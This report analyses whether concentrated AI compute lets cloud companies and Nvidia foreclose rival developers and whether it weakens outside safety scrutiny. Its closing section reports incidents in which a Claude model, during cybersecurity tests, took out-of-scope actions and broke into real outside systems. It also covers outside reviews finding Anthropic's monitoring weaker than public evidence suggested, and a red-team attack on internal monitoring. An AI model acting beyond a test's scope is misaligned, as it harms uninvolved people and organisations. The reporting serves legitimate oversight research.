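Shutting out a rival can hurt it without hurting customers. If the cloud company rents the chips to another developer with an equally good model, customers may hardly notice. In a shortage, refusing one developer can leave the total supply of compute unchanged.

The Commission's draft considers how many rivals the supplier would foreclose and how important they are to competition. It describes two ways partial foreclosure does harm. Worse access to an input can weaken a rival in its own market, or the supplier can use its power to overcharge for the input, which is harmful even if the rival remains just as strong. The threat of foreclosure alone may also deter a new company from entering.

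Threats and lost innovation are much harder to measure than prices. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that several of the draft's theories depend on "contestable predictions about distant and uncertain future market conditions". Associazione Antitrust Italiana's *Response to the Commissions Public Consultation on the Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) warns that counting effects on innovation, investment and expansion could make harm easier to establish. These criticisms are fair, but a test restricted to current prices would suit AI poorly, because developers compete largely through their next models and many sell their current ones below cost. A better test would require a specific prediction, such as which training run the developer would delay and by how long.

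An investigator also has to subtract any benefits of integration. When two companies with market power each add a profit margin, customers pay both, and a company that owns both stages has reason to charge less. Suppose the computing for a unit of AI service costs $4, and customers buy 12 − *P* million units at a price of *P* dollars. A cloud company that is the only supplier would charge a separate developer $8 per unit, and the developer would charge customers $10. If one company did both, its most profitable price would be $8, and sales would rise from 2 million units to 4 million. The benefit is smaller if the developer already gets its computing near cost, or if competition keeps either margin low.

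### What happened in other industries

Economists have tested foreclosure more thoroughly in industries with many local markets and good price data. Their results differ a lot.

*The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu, 2018) studied American regional sports channels from 2000 to 2010. Cable companies owned some of these channels, and satellite companies wanted to carry them too. Federal rules generally required the owners to supply their competitors, but a loophole let them withhold channels in Philadelphia and San Diego. The researchers used data on viewing, subscriptions, prices and fees to model how viewers choose and companies bargain, then simulated the market under different ownership.

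They found that cable companies had an incentive to withhold channels from rivals or charge them more. But integration also led companies to cut prices and carry their own channels more widely, and viewers gained on average when regulators enforced the access rules. Integrated companies behaved as if a dollar earned by their other division was worth only about 80 cents. If a cloud company discounted its model's profits by the same amount, the basic threshold in the refusal example would rise from 50% to about 63%.

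Justine Hastings and Richard Gilbert's 2005 paper, *Market Power, Vertical Integration and the Wholesale Price of Gasoline*, studies the refiner Tosco's 1997 acquisition of Unocal's refineries and petrol stations on the American West Coast. Tosco also sold petrol wholesale to independent stations. The merger increased its competition with those stations more in some cities than in others, so the paper could compare changes in wholesale prices across cities. Tosco's wholesale prices rose more where it had more to gain from weakening the independents, which is evidence that it was raising rivals' costs. This design is probably the closest model for a study of compute prices, although it doesn't show how much more drivers paid.

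Studies of another petrol merger show how much results can depend on the data. Hastings (2004) found that after ARCO took over stations from the independent chain Thrifty in California, prices at nearby stations rose by about 5 cents a gallon. Christopher Taylor, Nicholas Kreisle and Paul Zimmerman (2010) used a different source of station prices and found almost no effect.

*Cementing Relationships* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2007) followed American cement and concrete plants over several decades and found little sign of foreclosure. As companies that owned both kinds of plant took a larger share of local markets, concrete prices fell, output rose and new companies kept entering at the same rate. The companies that owned both were more productive, apparently because they coordinated deliveries better. But companies with large local concrete businesses and no cement plants were just as productive,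 so the gains came from scale and didn't require owning the supplier. Similarly, a cloud company that says it has to own a model developer to use its chips efficiently might be able to get the same gains from scale alone.

*The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall, 2020) studied Coca-Cola and PepsiCo's purchases of bottling companies, some of which also bottled Dr Pepper. Prices of the buyers' own drinks fell and Dr Pepper's rose, each by roughly 1%. A cloud company that sells both its own AI model and a rival's has a similar reason to lower the price of its own model and raise the price of the rival's, even if it never withholds chips from the rival.

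These studies show that rivals can face higher costs while some customers pay lower prices, so an investigator needs to measure both. The studies do not support a single presumption to apply to AI.

### Records that would decide an AI case

Public information is rarely enough to distinguish foreclosure from ordinary scarcity. The International Competition Network's *MWG RPs on Non Horizontal Mergers* (2024), a guide for competition authorities, recommends data on prices, capacity and tenders, and considers relevant internal documents highly valuable. For compute, five kinds of records would be especially useful:

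- **Allocation queues** list who asked for chips, when they asked and who moved ahead of them. The reasons given at the time for changing the order are more useful than explanations written after a complaint.
- **Contract terms** include minimum spending, exclusivity, priority for new chips and the cloud company's right to take capacity back. Investigators need side agreements too, because an investment deal may contain terms that the rental contract does not.
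- **Internal valuations** are the cloud company's own estimates of what its chips earn from renting, from its own model and from weakening a competitor. They could replace the invented figures in the refusal example.
- **Delivery times by customer** show the gap between the promised date and the date when the chips were ready to use.
- **Prices matched by volume** compare customers who bought similar amounts of the same chip for the same period. A developer that pays 10% less than the average customer is still paying too much if others with equally large orders get 25% off.

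Investigators could also use delivery records for a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a cloud company launches its own model, and a competing developer's average wait for chips then rises from 60 days to 110. Over the same period, the average wait for similar customers that don't sell models rises from 60 days to 90. A general chip shortage probably explains 30 days of the developer's extra wait, leaving 20 unexplained. Before attributing those 20 days to foreclosure, an investigator should check whether the developer had begun ordering larger clusters or newer chips.

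The most revealing record may be a rejected bid. In a shortage, a cloud company can explain almost any refusal by saying that someone else needed the chips. That explanation is much less convincing if the rival offered a higher price for the same chips on the same terms and was as likely to pay. The company would then have given up rental income to keep chips from a competitor, and its internal valuations might show what it expected in return.

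## What markets and investigations show about foreclosure so far

No competition authority appears to have published a case in which a compute owner turned down a rival's better offer or deliberately kept a rival developer waiting for chips. Authorities have established a fair amount about who depends on whom in cloud computing, and they suspect Nvidia of several kinds of exclusion but have not proved any. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, have grown faster than the industry they rent from. Their growth is hard to reconcile with widespread refusal to supply, but it does not rule out subtler harm or harm to smaller developers.

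### What authorities have found about cloud companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closest to examining AI compute directly. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. They found that the cloud companies had received equity in the AI developers, rights to a share of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude other suppliers. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

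These findings are solid because they come from documents the companies had to supply. The staff were also concerned that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or that any developer had gone without chips. Their report therefore supports the first link in the chain from concentration to harm, which is control. It also describes contract terms that create incentives, which belong to the second link. The report is out of date on OpenAI because Microsoft has since given up exclusivity.

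Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further in July 2025, but its findings were about cloud computing in general. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It concluded that technical barriers and charges for moving data out of a cloud weakened competition. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms for software such as Windows Server put Amazon's and Google's clouds at a disadvantage.

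The licensing finding is the closest this industry has to an official finding of input foreclosure, since a cloud company made an input worse value for its rivals. But the input was software, and the rivals were two of the largest companies in the world. The finding shows that a cloud company may find it worthwhile to raise its rivals' costs. The incentive could be stronger with chips during a shortage, because a supplier can rent the same chips to someone else.

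On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that these are the first cloud services to come under the law and that the investigations took just over a year. Neither service had met the law's numerical tests, one of which is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count.

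The Commission relied on a broader assessment instead. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission concluded the two clouds have held a strong position for nearly two decades and that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave. The Commission also thinks large investments in AI are reinforcing both problems. This is another finding about control, because designation requires an entrenched position but not misconduct.

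The finding is only indirectly about AI compute. Kirkwood puts AWS's share of the world cloud market at about 28%, Azure's at 21% and Google's at 14%. Google owns more AI compute than Amazon or Microsoft, but the Commission did not designate its cloud.

AWS and Azure have six months to comply. Kirkwood expects rules on data portability and switching between software services to help customers leave, but says few of the law's other duties suit cloud computing. From June 2027, researchers could compare how many customers leave AWS and Azure with how many leave Google's cloud. If departures rise only at AWS and Azure, lock-in was probably keeping some customers there. The comparison would overstate the effect if customers delayed moving until the rules applied, and Google could distort it by changing its own terms.

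### What authorities suspect about Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since at least 2024. SCMP's *Nvidia subpoenaed by US Justice Department in escalating antitrust probe* reported in September 2024 that the department was sending legally binding requests for evidence, and that a complaint could focus on whether Nvidia makes it harder to switch suppliers. Nvidia has also disclosed requests for information from regulators in the EU, Britain, China and South Korea, according to PYMNTS's *Report: DOJ Sends Tech Companies Subpoenas in Nvidia Antitrust Probe*. The requests cover its chip sales, how it allocates supply and its partnerships with model developers. Nvidia says it competes on the strength of its products and follows the law.

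The most specific public allegation comes from Jim Keller, who runs the competing chip company Tenstorrent. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that customers often feel pressure to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to be sure of getting its AI chips, though he did not think this was illegal. Fortune adds that the department would probably have to find the tie in contracts, and an industry analyst told the magazine that chipmakers have always rationed supply under schedules that both sides accept in advance. Allocation records might therefore be more revealing than contracts. If customers moved down the queue for chips after turning down the networking equipment, and similar customers who bought it did not, that would suggest Nvidia was tying the two products.

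The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026), a summary of reporting by Semafor. The separate investigations into the companies Megaspeed and Supermicro are not evidence that Nvidia excluded anyone.

**Groq.** In December 2025 Nvidia agreed a $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and several other executives, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

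Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but without its founder it may no longer be much of a competitor. Stanciuc expects the case to be difficult, because under antitrust law the question is generally whether control of a company has changed hands. Even if investigators proved that Nvidia avoided a review, they would need separate evidence of harm to competition. They would have to show that Groq would otherwise have taken sales from Nvidia, using evidence such as large pending orders or internal Nvidia documents describing Groq as a threat.

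In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so any harm is still a prediction.

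Nvidia would not need many extra chip sales to make up for damaging Hugging Face, whose annual revenue is only $150 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). If Nvidia made $20,000 of profit on each extra chip (an invented figure), 7,500 extra sales would replace all of that revenue, and about 645,000 would cover the entire purchase price. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents.

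It is therefore fairly easy to imagine why Nvidia would want to exclude rivals' chips, but harder to establish that it could. Anyone can download an open model and host it elsewhere, so a crude attempt at exclusion might just drive developers to another site. Nvidia could do more by making the site's tools work best with its own software and letting support for other chips lag. An investigator could check for this by comparing how long each new model takes to run properly on AMD's and Google's chips before and after the purchase.

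**Financing.** In August 2026, The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped financing AI cloud companies in return for a share of their revenue, less than two months after it began. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) says the financing was meant to help new cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips. Cheap finance helps small clouds compete with the hyperscalers, but it could also make them reluctant to buy from AMD. The pause is weak evidence of which effect was larger, since a cautious company might drop even a lawful scheme while under investigation.

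Most of these theories are about Nvidia excluding other chip designers. That would harm developers indirectly, through higher prices or worse chips, unlike a cloud company withholding compute from a rival's model. A reported FTC investigation of Arm fits the input foreclosure pattern better, because Arm sells the basic designs for processors and, as Bologa describes, now competes in data-centre chips itself.

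European authorities have not ruled on Nvidia either. In July 2026, France's competition authority described its long-running investigation as almost complete, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026), but Stan still listed it as open in late October. In December the authority co-hosted a G7 meeting on competition in key AI inputs, which it announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026).

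The European Commission may not be able to review the Hugging Face purchase in the usual way. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and Hugging Face earns far less than that. Nvidia is challenging the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, another small company, and Bologa expects a court ruling in December 2026. If authorities cannot examine deals like these, the lack of findings against Nvidia is weaker evidence that it has done nothing wrong.

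| Inquiry | Position in December 2026 | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| FTC staff study of AI partnerships | Published, no violation alleged | Control, and terms that create incentives |
| CMA cloud decision | Published, harm to competition found | Changed conduct, but in general cloud services and software |
| EU designation of AWS and Azure | Made, compliance due in June 2027 | Control |
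| Justice Department on Nvidia's sales | Open | A competitor's allegation that Nvidia uses its control |
| Justice Department on Groq | Open | The terms of the deal, with no proven effect |
| Justice Department on Hugging Face | Open, purchase not complete | A prediction that Nvidia would use its control |
| French investigation of Nvidia | No ruling | Nothing published |

### Renters that outgrew the industry

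OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 590,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 2.9 million a year later. The world's stock of AI compute tripled over that year. If the two companies had only kept pace, they would have had about 1.8 million, so they ended the year with about 65% more than that. The difference falls to about 30% if OpenAI's compute is estimated from its cloud spending instead of its power capacity, but even that is hard to explain if their suppliers were trying to hold them back.

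OpenAI and Anthropic both kept adding compute suppliers. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave. OpenAI had already added Google and Amazon. Meta owns many chips but has also rented from Google since late 2025. Google therefore rents chips to three of the main rivals to its Gemini models.

Anthropic's most surprising supplier is SpaceX, which owns xAI, another frontier developer. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

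The deal shows that a company will sometimes let a rival use a whole data centre, but SpaceX had little reason to refuse, because xAI's model was probably too weak to win many of the customers Anthropic would have lost. SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so it could supply Anthropic and still have plenty of chips for itself. Google's deals are better evidence, because Google could expect its own models to win many of the customers that OpenAI or Anthropic lost.

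Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. If the $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e per hour. At $2.35, the hourly rate SemiAnalysis found for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, the same money would rent about 730,000 H100e. To get that many, Anthropic would need about 430,000 from Colossus 2, which had roughly 250,000 at the end of 2025. A high price could be a sign of partial foreclosure, but it could equally be what anyone would pay for that many chips in one place, at short notice, during a shortage. Other potential tenants' bids would help distinguish these explanations.

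OpenAI and Anthropic are also a poor sample of developers, since people study them because they succeeded. A fairer test would start from a list made before anyone knew who would succeed. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces a 2023 breakdown of spending on AI models in which Anthropic was too small for its own category and was grouped under "others" with Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, IBM and several more. Anthropic has since become one of the world's largest users of compute, and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. A researcher could ask every company on that list how many chips it wanted each year, what suppliers offered and at what price. Some probably fell behind because they lacked money or customers, and some may have been unable to get chips.

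Without that information, the success of two renters should change a researcher's mind only a little. For example, a researcher might start out thinking it 50% likely that foreclosure is common. She might also think there is a 90% chance that at least two renters would flourish if foreclosure were rare, and a 60% chance if it were common, because suppliers might spare their best customers. Seeing two renters flourish should then lower her estimate that foreclosure is common from 50% to 40%. These percentages are guesses, but the 60% figure would have to be very low for two success stories to settle the question.

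Ownership stakes further weaken the evidence. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. Refusing to supply a developer they partly own would hurt their own investment, so the experience of these two developers may be a poor guide to how suppliers treat a developer with no such shareholder. However, Google also supplies Meta, in which it has no stake, and OpenAI, in which it has no known stake. Ownership stakes also do not explain why SpaceX rented compute to Anthropic.

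Large cloud customers may also leave others short of chips, even if no supplier intends to exclude anyone. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If cloud companies prefer one customer that signs for hundreds of thousands of chips to a thousand small ones, small developers will have trouble finding chips. The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that they were not shut out, but it may also have made chips harder for other developers to get.

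### Many suppliers, and prices that fell and then rose

*Compute for Gen AI* (2025), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, makes the fullest case that compute is a competitive market. It concludes that competition was increasing and that regulation might be premature. Amazon Web Services commissioned the report, and the consultancy states that the client chose the question but that the conclusions are the consultancy's own. Copenhagen Economics did the research between April and June 2025, using public information.

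Its first piece of evidence is that more than 100 companies offered compute for generative AI, and 48 sold servers with Nvidia's chips for customers to run themselves. Several newer cloud companies were at least doubling their revenue each year. Entry on this scale counts against the idea that the hyperscalers can keep new clouds out.

A count of suppliers does not measure how much they can supply. A hundred clouds with 1,000 H100e each would together have a third of the capacity of Colossus 1. Copenhagen Economics says it could not determine which suppliers were real substitutes for one another, or whether conditions differed between training a model and running one. In a footnote, it cites an estimate that the three largest clouds had about 75% of the public cloud market but nearly 96% of new public cloud AI projects.

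Copenhagen Economics also cites a survey, published by Google Cloud, in which 93% of AI developers and users got compute from more than one source. That figure includes anyone who combines a single cloud with their own servers. Using several sources is also much easier for a business that runs a finished model than for a developer training a frontier model.

Many of the new clouds depend on the companies they are supposed to compete with and keep in check. Most buy their chips from Nvidia, and CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from Microsoft. We also can't count the clouds and developers that never started because they or potential investors expected them to be refused chips. If exclusion is very effective, there may be few excluded companies to interview. Entry rates are therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how many companies would have entered otherwise.

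The price evidence is weaker than it looks. The study reports that the inflation-adjusted price of a given amount of chip performance fell by about 74% after 2019, and that chips' performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. That rate of improvement alone would cut the price by 73% in five years and 79% in six, so better hardware could explain the whole fall even if suppliers' profit margins had not changed.

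Rental prices fell faster, from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. Increased competition may have contributed to the fall, but the $8 was a shortage price and supply was catching up. Prices rose again in the shortage of early 2026.

The study had assumed that demand for generative AI compute would grow by an average of 39% a year until 2030. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70%, but customers still bid prices up. Prices can rise like this in a competitive market too. Without data on costs and margins, neither the falling prices of 2024 nor the rising prices of 2026 are good evidence of how competitive the market is.

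### How quickly the model market changed

Predictions about foreclosure depend on how long a lead in AI lasts, and two versions of a paper by the economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra provide a useful test. In September 2023 they circulated a draft that described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead and OpenAI as having most of the sales. By November 2024 they had revised it to describe "fierce competition", with models from 16 developers rated above the original GPT-4.

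Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the three highest-rated model families. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Meta gave its Llama models away, so other companies could build on them without paying for the initial training. OpenAI responded by updating GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months and cutting the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

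The count of 16 exaggerates the change somewhat, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then. Ratings of the newest models are more informative. They came from users who compared two models' answers without any fixed standard, and a gap of Δ points means that the higher-rated model should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so OpenAI's model should have beaten Google's about 55% of the time. OpenAI's model should have beaten the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points, about 71% of the time. The leaders were close in points, although OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue.

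The 2024 ranking did not last either. Anthropic was fourth, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by November its best public model scored higher than OpenAI's on Anthropic's own index. xAI, which was third, now rents a data centre to Anthropic. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, and that those two might come to dominate the use of compute.

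So the leader changed, as one would expect in a contestable market, but the group at the front may be getting smaller. Korinek and Vipra had allowed for that, warning even in their 2024 version about vertical integration and about economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. Their first draft described 2023 reasonably well but would have been a bad forecast for 2024, because it is hard to tell from a snapshot of a market who is about to enter.

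A lead in models may last a year or so, and the Justice Department has already spent more than two years investigating Nvidia. Investigators who claim that a compute owner will shut out a rival should therefore say when they expect the harm to appear, so that others can check. Competition among models can also increase while ownership of compute becomes more concentrated, as happened in 2024, when the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose. Competition might have increased more if ownership had been more dispersed, but the rankings cannot show whether it would have.

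### Ability, incentive and effect

**Ability.** Some suppliers could probably seriously harm a developer, at least for a while. The evidence is strongest for Nvidia, which most cloud companies depend on, and for any cloud company whose customers could not find chips elsewhere in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed because each has at least four suppliers, though neither could quickly replace its largest one. A small developer with a single supplier and a contract about to end is much more exposed.

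**Incentive.** Suppliers' behaviour suggests that they usually earn more by renting chips to the largest developers than by refusing. Google is the most persuasive example because it has the most to gain from weaker rivals and still rents chips to them. Renting to rivals does not show that Google charges them a fair price or gives them new chips as promptly as it gives them to its own developers. The CMA's finding about Microsoft's software licences is a reason to take the possibility of worse terms seriously. Small developers bring in less rent and seldom have a cloud company as a shareholder, so a supplier has less to lose by treating them badly, although it also has less to gain.

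Evidence of an effect is the weakest part of the case for foreclosure. There is no public example of a developer delaying or abandoning a training run because a competitor withheld chips, or of customers paying more as a result. Cloud companies probably do not routinely refuse chips to leading developers. It is much more plausible that smaller developers get worse terms because they compete with their suppliers, but nobody seems to have tested this. Regulators have asked Nvidia how it allocates supply, so some may already hold records that would help test it for chips. To test it for cloud rental, an authority would have to ask similar questions about little-known developers.

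## Testing the link to independent safety scrutiny

Outsiders could miss dangerous flaws in frontier models because they lack compute or because developers don't give them enough access to the models. The claim that concentrated compute weakens scrutiny mostly relies on outsiders lacking compute. Several studies link compute to who publishes AI research, who trains large models and whose papers get cited, but none measures safety scrutiny directly. Recent agreements between developers and outside evaluators suggest that access matters more than compute, though nobody has run an experiment that would separate their effects.

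### What to measure

Outside scrutiny has four parts: who examines a model, how deeply, how soon, and how freely they can publish what they find.

The easiest thing to count is which outside organisations tested a model. For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers who had tested a particular model before release, and for which risks. OpenAI named the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. A researcher could collect such lists for every new frontier model. But developers supply the answers themselves, and one thorough test may reveal more than five brief ones.

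Evaluators' access to a model varies widely. Someone with an ordinary account can use only the released model with its safeguards on. Developers can also let evaluators read the model's raw reasoning, switch off its safeguards, test copies saved during training (called checkpoints), search internal records and interview staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked with several levels of access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages missing from Anthropic's public risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

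The timing of outside testing matters because developers use models internally before they release them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version shortly before release is too late for harms that begin inside the company. Even a careful outside review can come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered risks from models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

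Evaluators' freedom to publish determines who benefits from their work. If they find a flaw but cannot publish it, the developer can still fix it, but customers and governments will not learn about it.

For each frontier model, a researcher could record the number of outside teams that evaluated it, how many weeks they worked, their level of access, how long before or after the model's first internal use they started, and whether the developer could block or edit their report. Combining these into one score would be a mistake, because the ranking would then depend on how the researcher weighted the developer's control over the report against the depth of the evaluation.

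### Why papers and citations are poor substitutes

Most research on compute and science uses conference papers or citations as measures because they are easy to count. In a count of papers, one that makes a translation system slightly faster counts as much as one that finds a dangerous behaviour. A dataset of conference papers would also miss METR's reviews of Anthropic, which METR published on its own website.

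Citations measure how useful other researchers find a paper. A popular test of mathematical ability may be cited thousands of times, while a report of a serious flaw may be cited very little if the developer fixes the flaw within a week. Both measures also exclude examinations whose results stay confidential, so a developer that allowed deep access but banned publication would appear to have no outside scrutiny.

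### What the studies of compute and research identify

The most ambitious design uses an unexpected breakthrough in 2012, when a team won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a model trained on graphics chips. Deep learning on such chips soon took over AI research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) treats this as a shock to AI conferences that left other computing conferences mostly unaffected. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 conferences and used the other conferences to estimate who would have published at AI conferences without the breakthrough.

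| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

These changes are large, since the technology companies averaged only 23 papers a year per computing conference. But they measure the effect of deep learning's rise, which made chips, data and trained people more valuable at the same time. Ahmed and Wahed cite evidence that companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, which could have shifted publications even if everyone had had the same chips. They analysed the wording of papers to show that compute was part of the explanation, but this method cannot measure how large a part.

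Top universities gained almost as much as the companies, although Ahmed and Wahed say that these universities also lacked compute and large datasets. This makes compute look less decisive. Many of the universities collaborated with companies, which may have made up for their lack of compute. The study also doesn't test the effect of concentrated ownership, because deep learning would have needed just as many chips if a thousand companies had owned them.

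*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines 650 notable models and counts as large those in the top quarter for compute compared with others of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone released 16 of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters, and academic institutions working alone released one.

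This is good evidence that universities have largely stopped training the biggest models. But it is a trend over time, so it cannot separate the effect of concentrated ownership from that of the rising cost of training. Besiroglu and colleagues expect scrutiny to suffer as universities drop out, but they do not measure scrutiny.

One of their own findings suggests that outsiders can study a model without being able to train it. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about BERT and closely related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Most of the groups that wrote these papers did not need to train their own BERT because they could use the one Google had released.

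The same pattern appears in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, which covers 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and a survey of 229 authors. Academics train few of the largest models, but they led 4,851 of the papers, or about three-quarters, while companies led 1,425. The most-used models were from Meta's Llama family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) anyone can download.

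The study's link between compute and citations is based on weak data. Only about 17% of papers reported how many GPUs were used. Among 140 papers with both a published number and an answer from the author, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than they had published. The typical paper on security, the category closest to safety testing, used fewer GPUs than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

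*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (August 2026) is more precise about hardware. It covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and measures GPU capability as the number of GPUs in a paper's largest setup multiplied by their maximum speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most capability had 84–90% of the total but only 27–32% of the citations, compared with about 20% if capability and citations were unrelated. After adjustment for factors such as topic and year, papers with ten times as much capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

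More compute therefore seems to bring a published paper little extra attention. Researchers may still need it, because the study misses projects that never started for lack of chips. Only 38.5% of the papers stated both the type and number of GPUs, and a team that used eight chips for an hour counts the same as one that used them for a year. Even a perfect version of the study would measure only the link between hardware and citations, which would hardly change if a safety team needed 500 chips to examine one model.

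### When more compute would help

A university with a thousand AI chips cannot run Claude on them, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Outsiders who study a closed model have to run it through the developer's service, so for them more compute means a bigger budget for queries. Whether a bigger budget helps depends on how rare the flaw is. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

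1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would give about a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The institute needed little compute, but it did need a version of the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

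If a flaw appears once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Flaws this rare matter when millions of people use a model, but a small organisation could easily run out of money before finding one.

Answering some questions also requires training models, which outsiders can do only with their own chips or a developer's help. To find out whether a training method makes models deceptive, researchers must train several models with and without it. Conclusions from small models may not hold for large ones. The 2026 position paper *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* argues that unequal access to compute determines which questions researchers ask and which results they can reproduce. That is plausible for training research, but the paper does not measure the effect.

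### When access would help more

A search by Anthropic shows how access and compute can work together. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the scan missed some records, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth incident.

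Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search needed a lot of compute and found no new incident as serious as the first four. But the missing incident turned up during preparation for an outside review, not in this search. No outsider could have searched those records at any price without Anthropic's permission.

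In other cases evaluators needed hardly any compute. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of that report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

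The public and private versions of the report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But METR, which had seen much more, concluded that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

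Testing a company's defences can also depend more on getting permission than on having hardware. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

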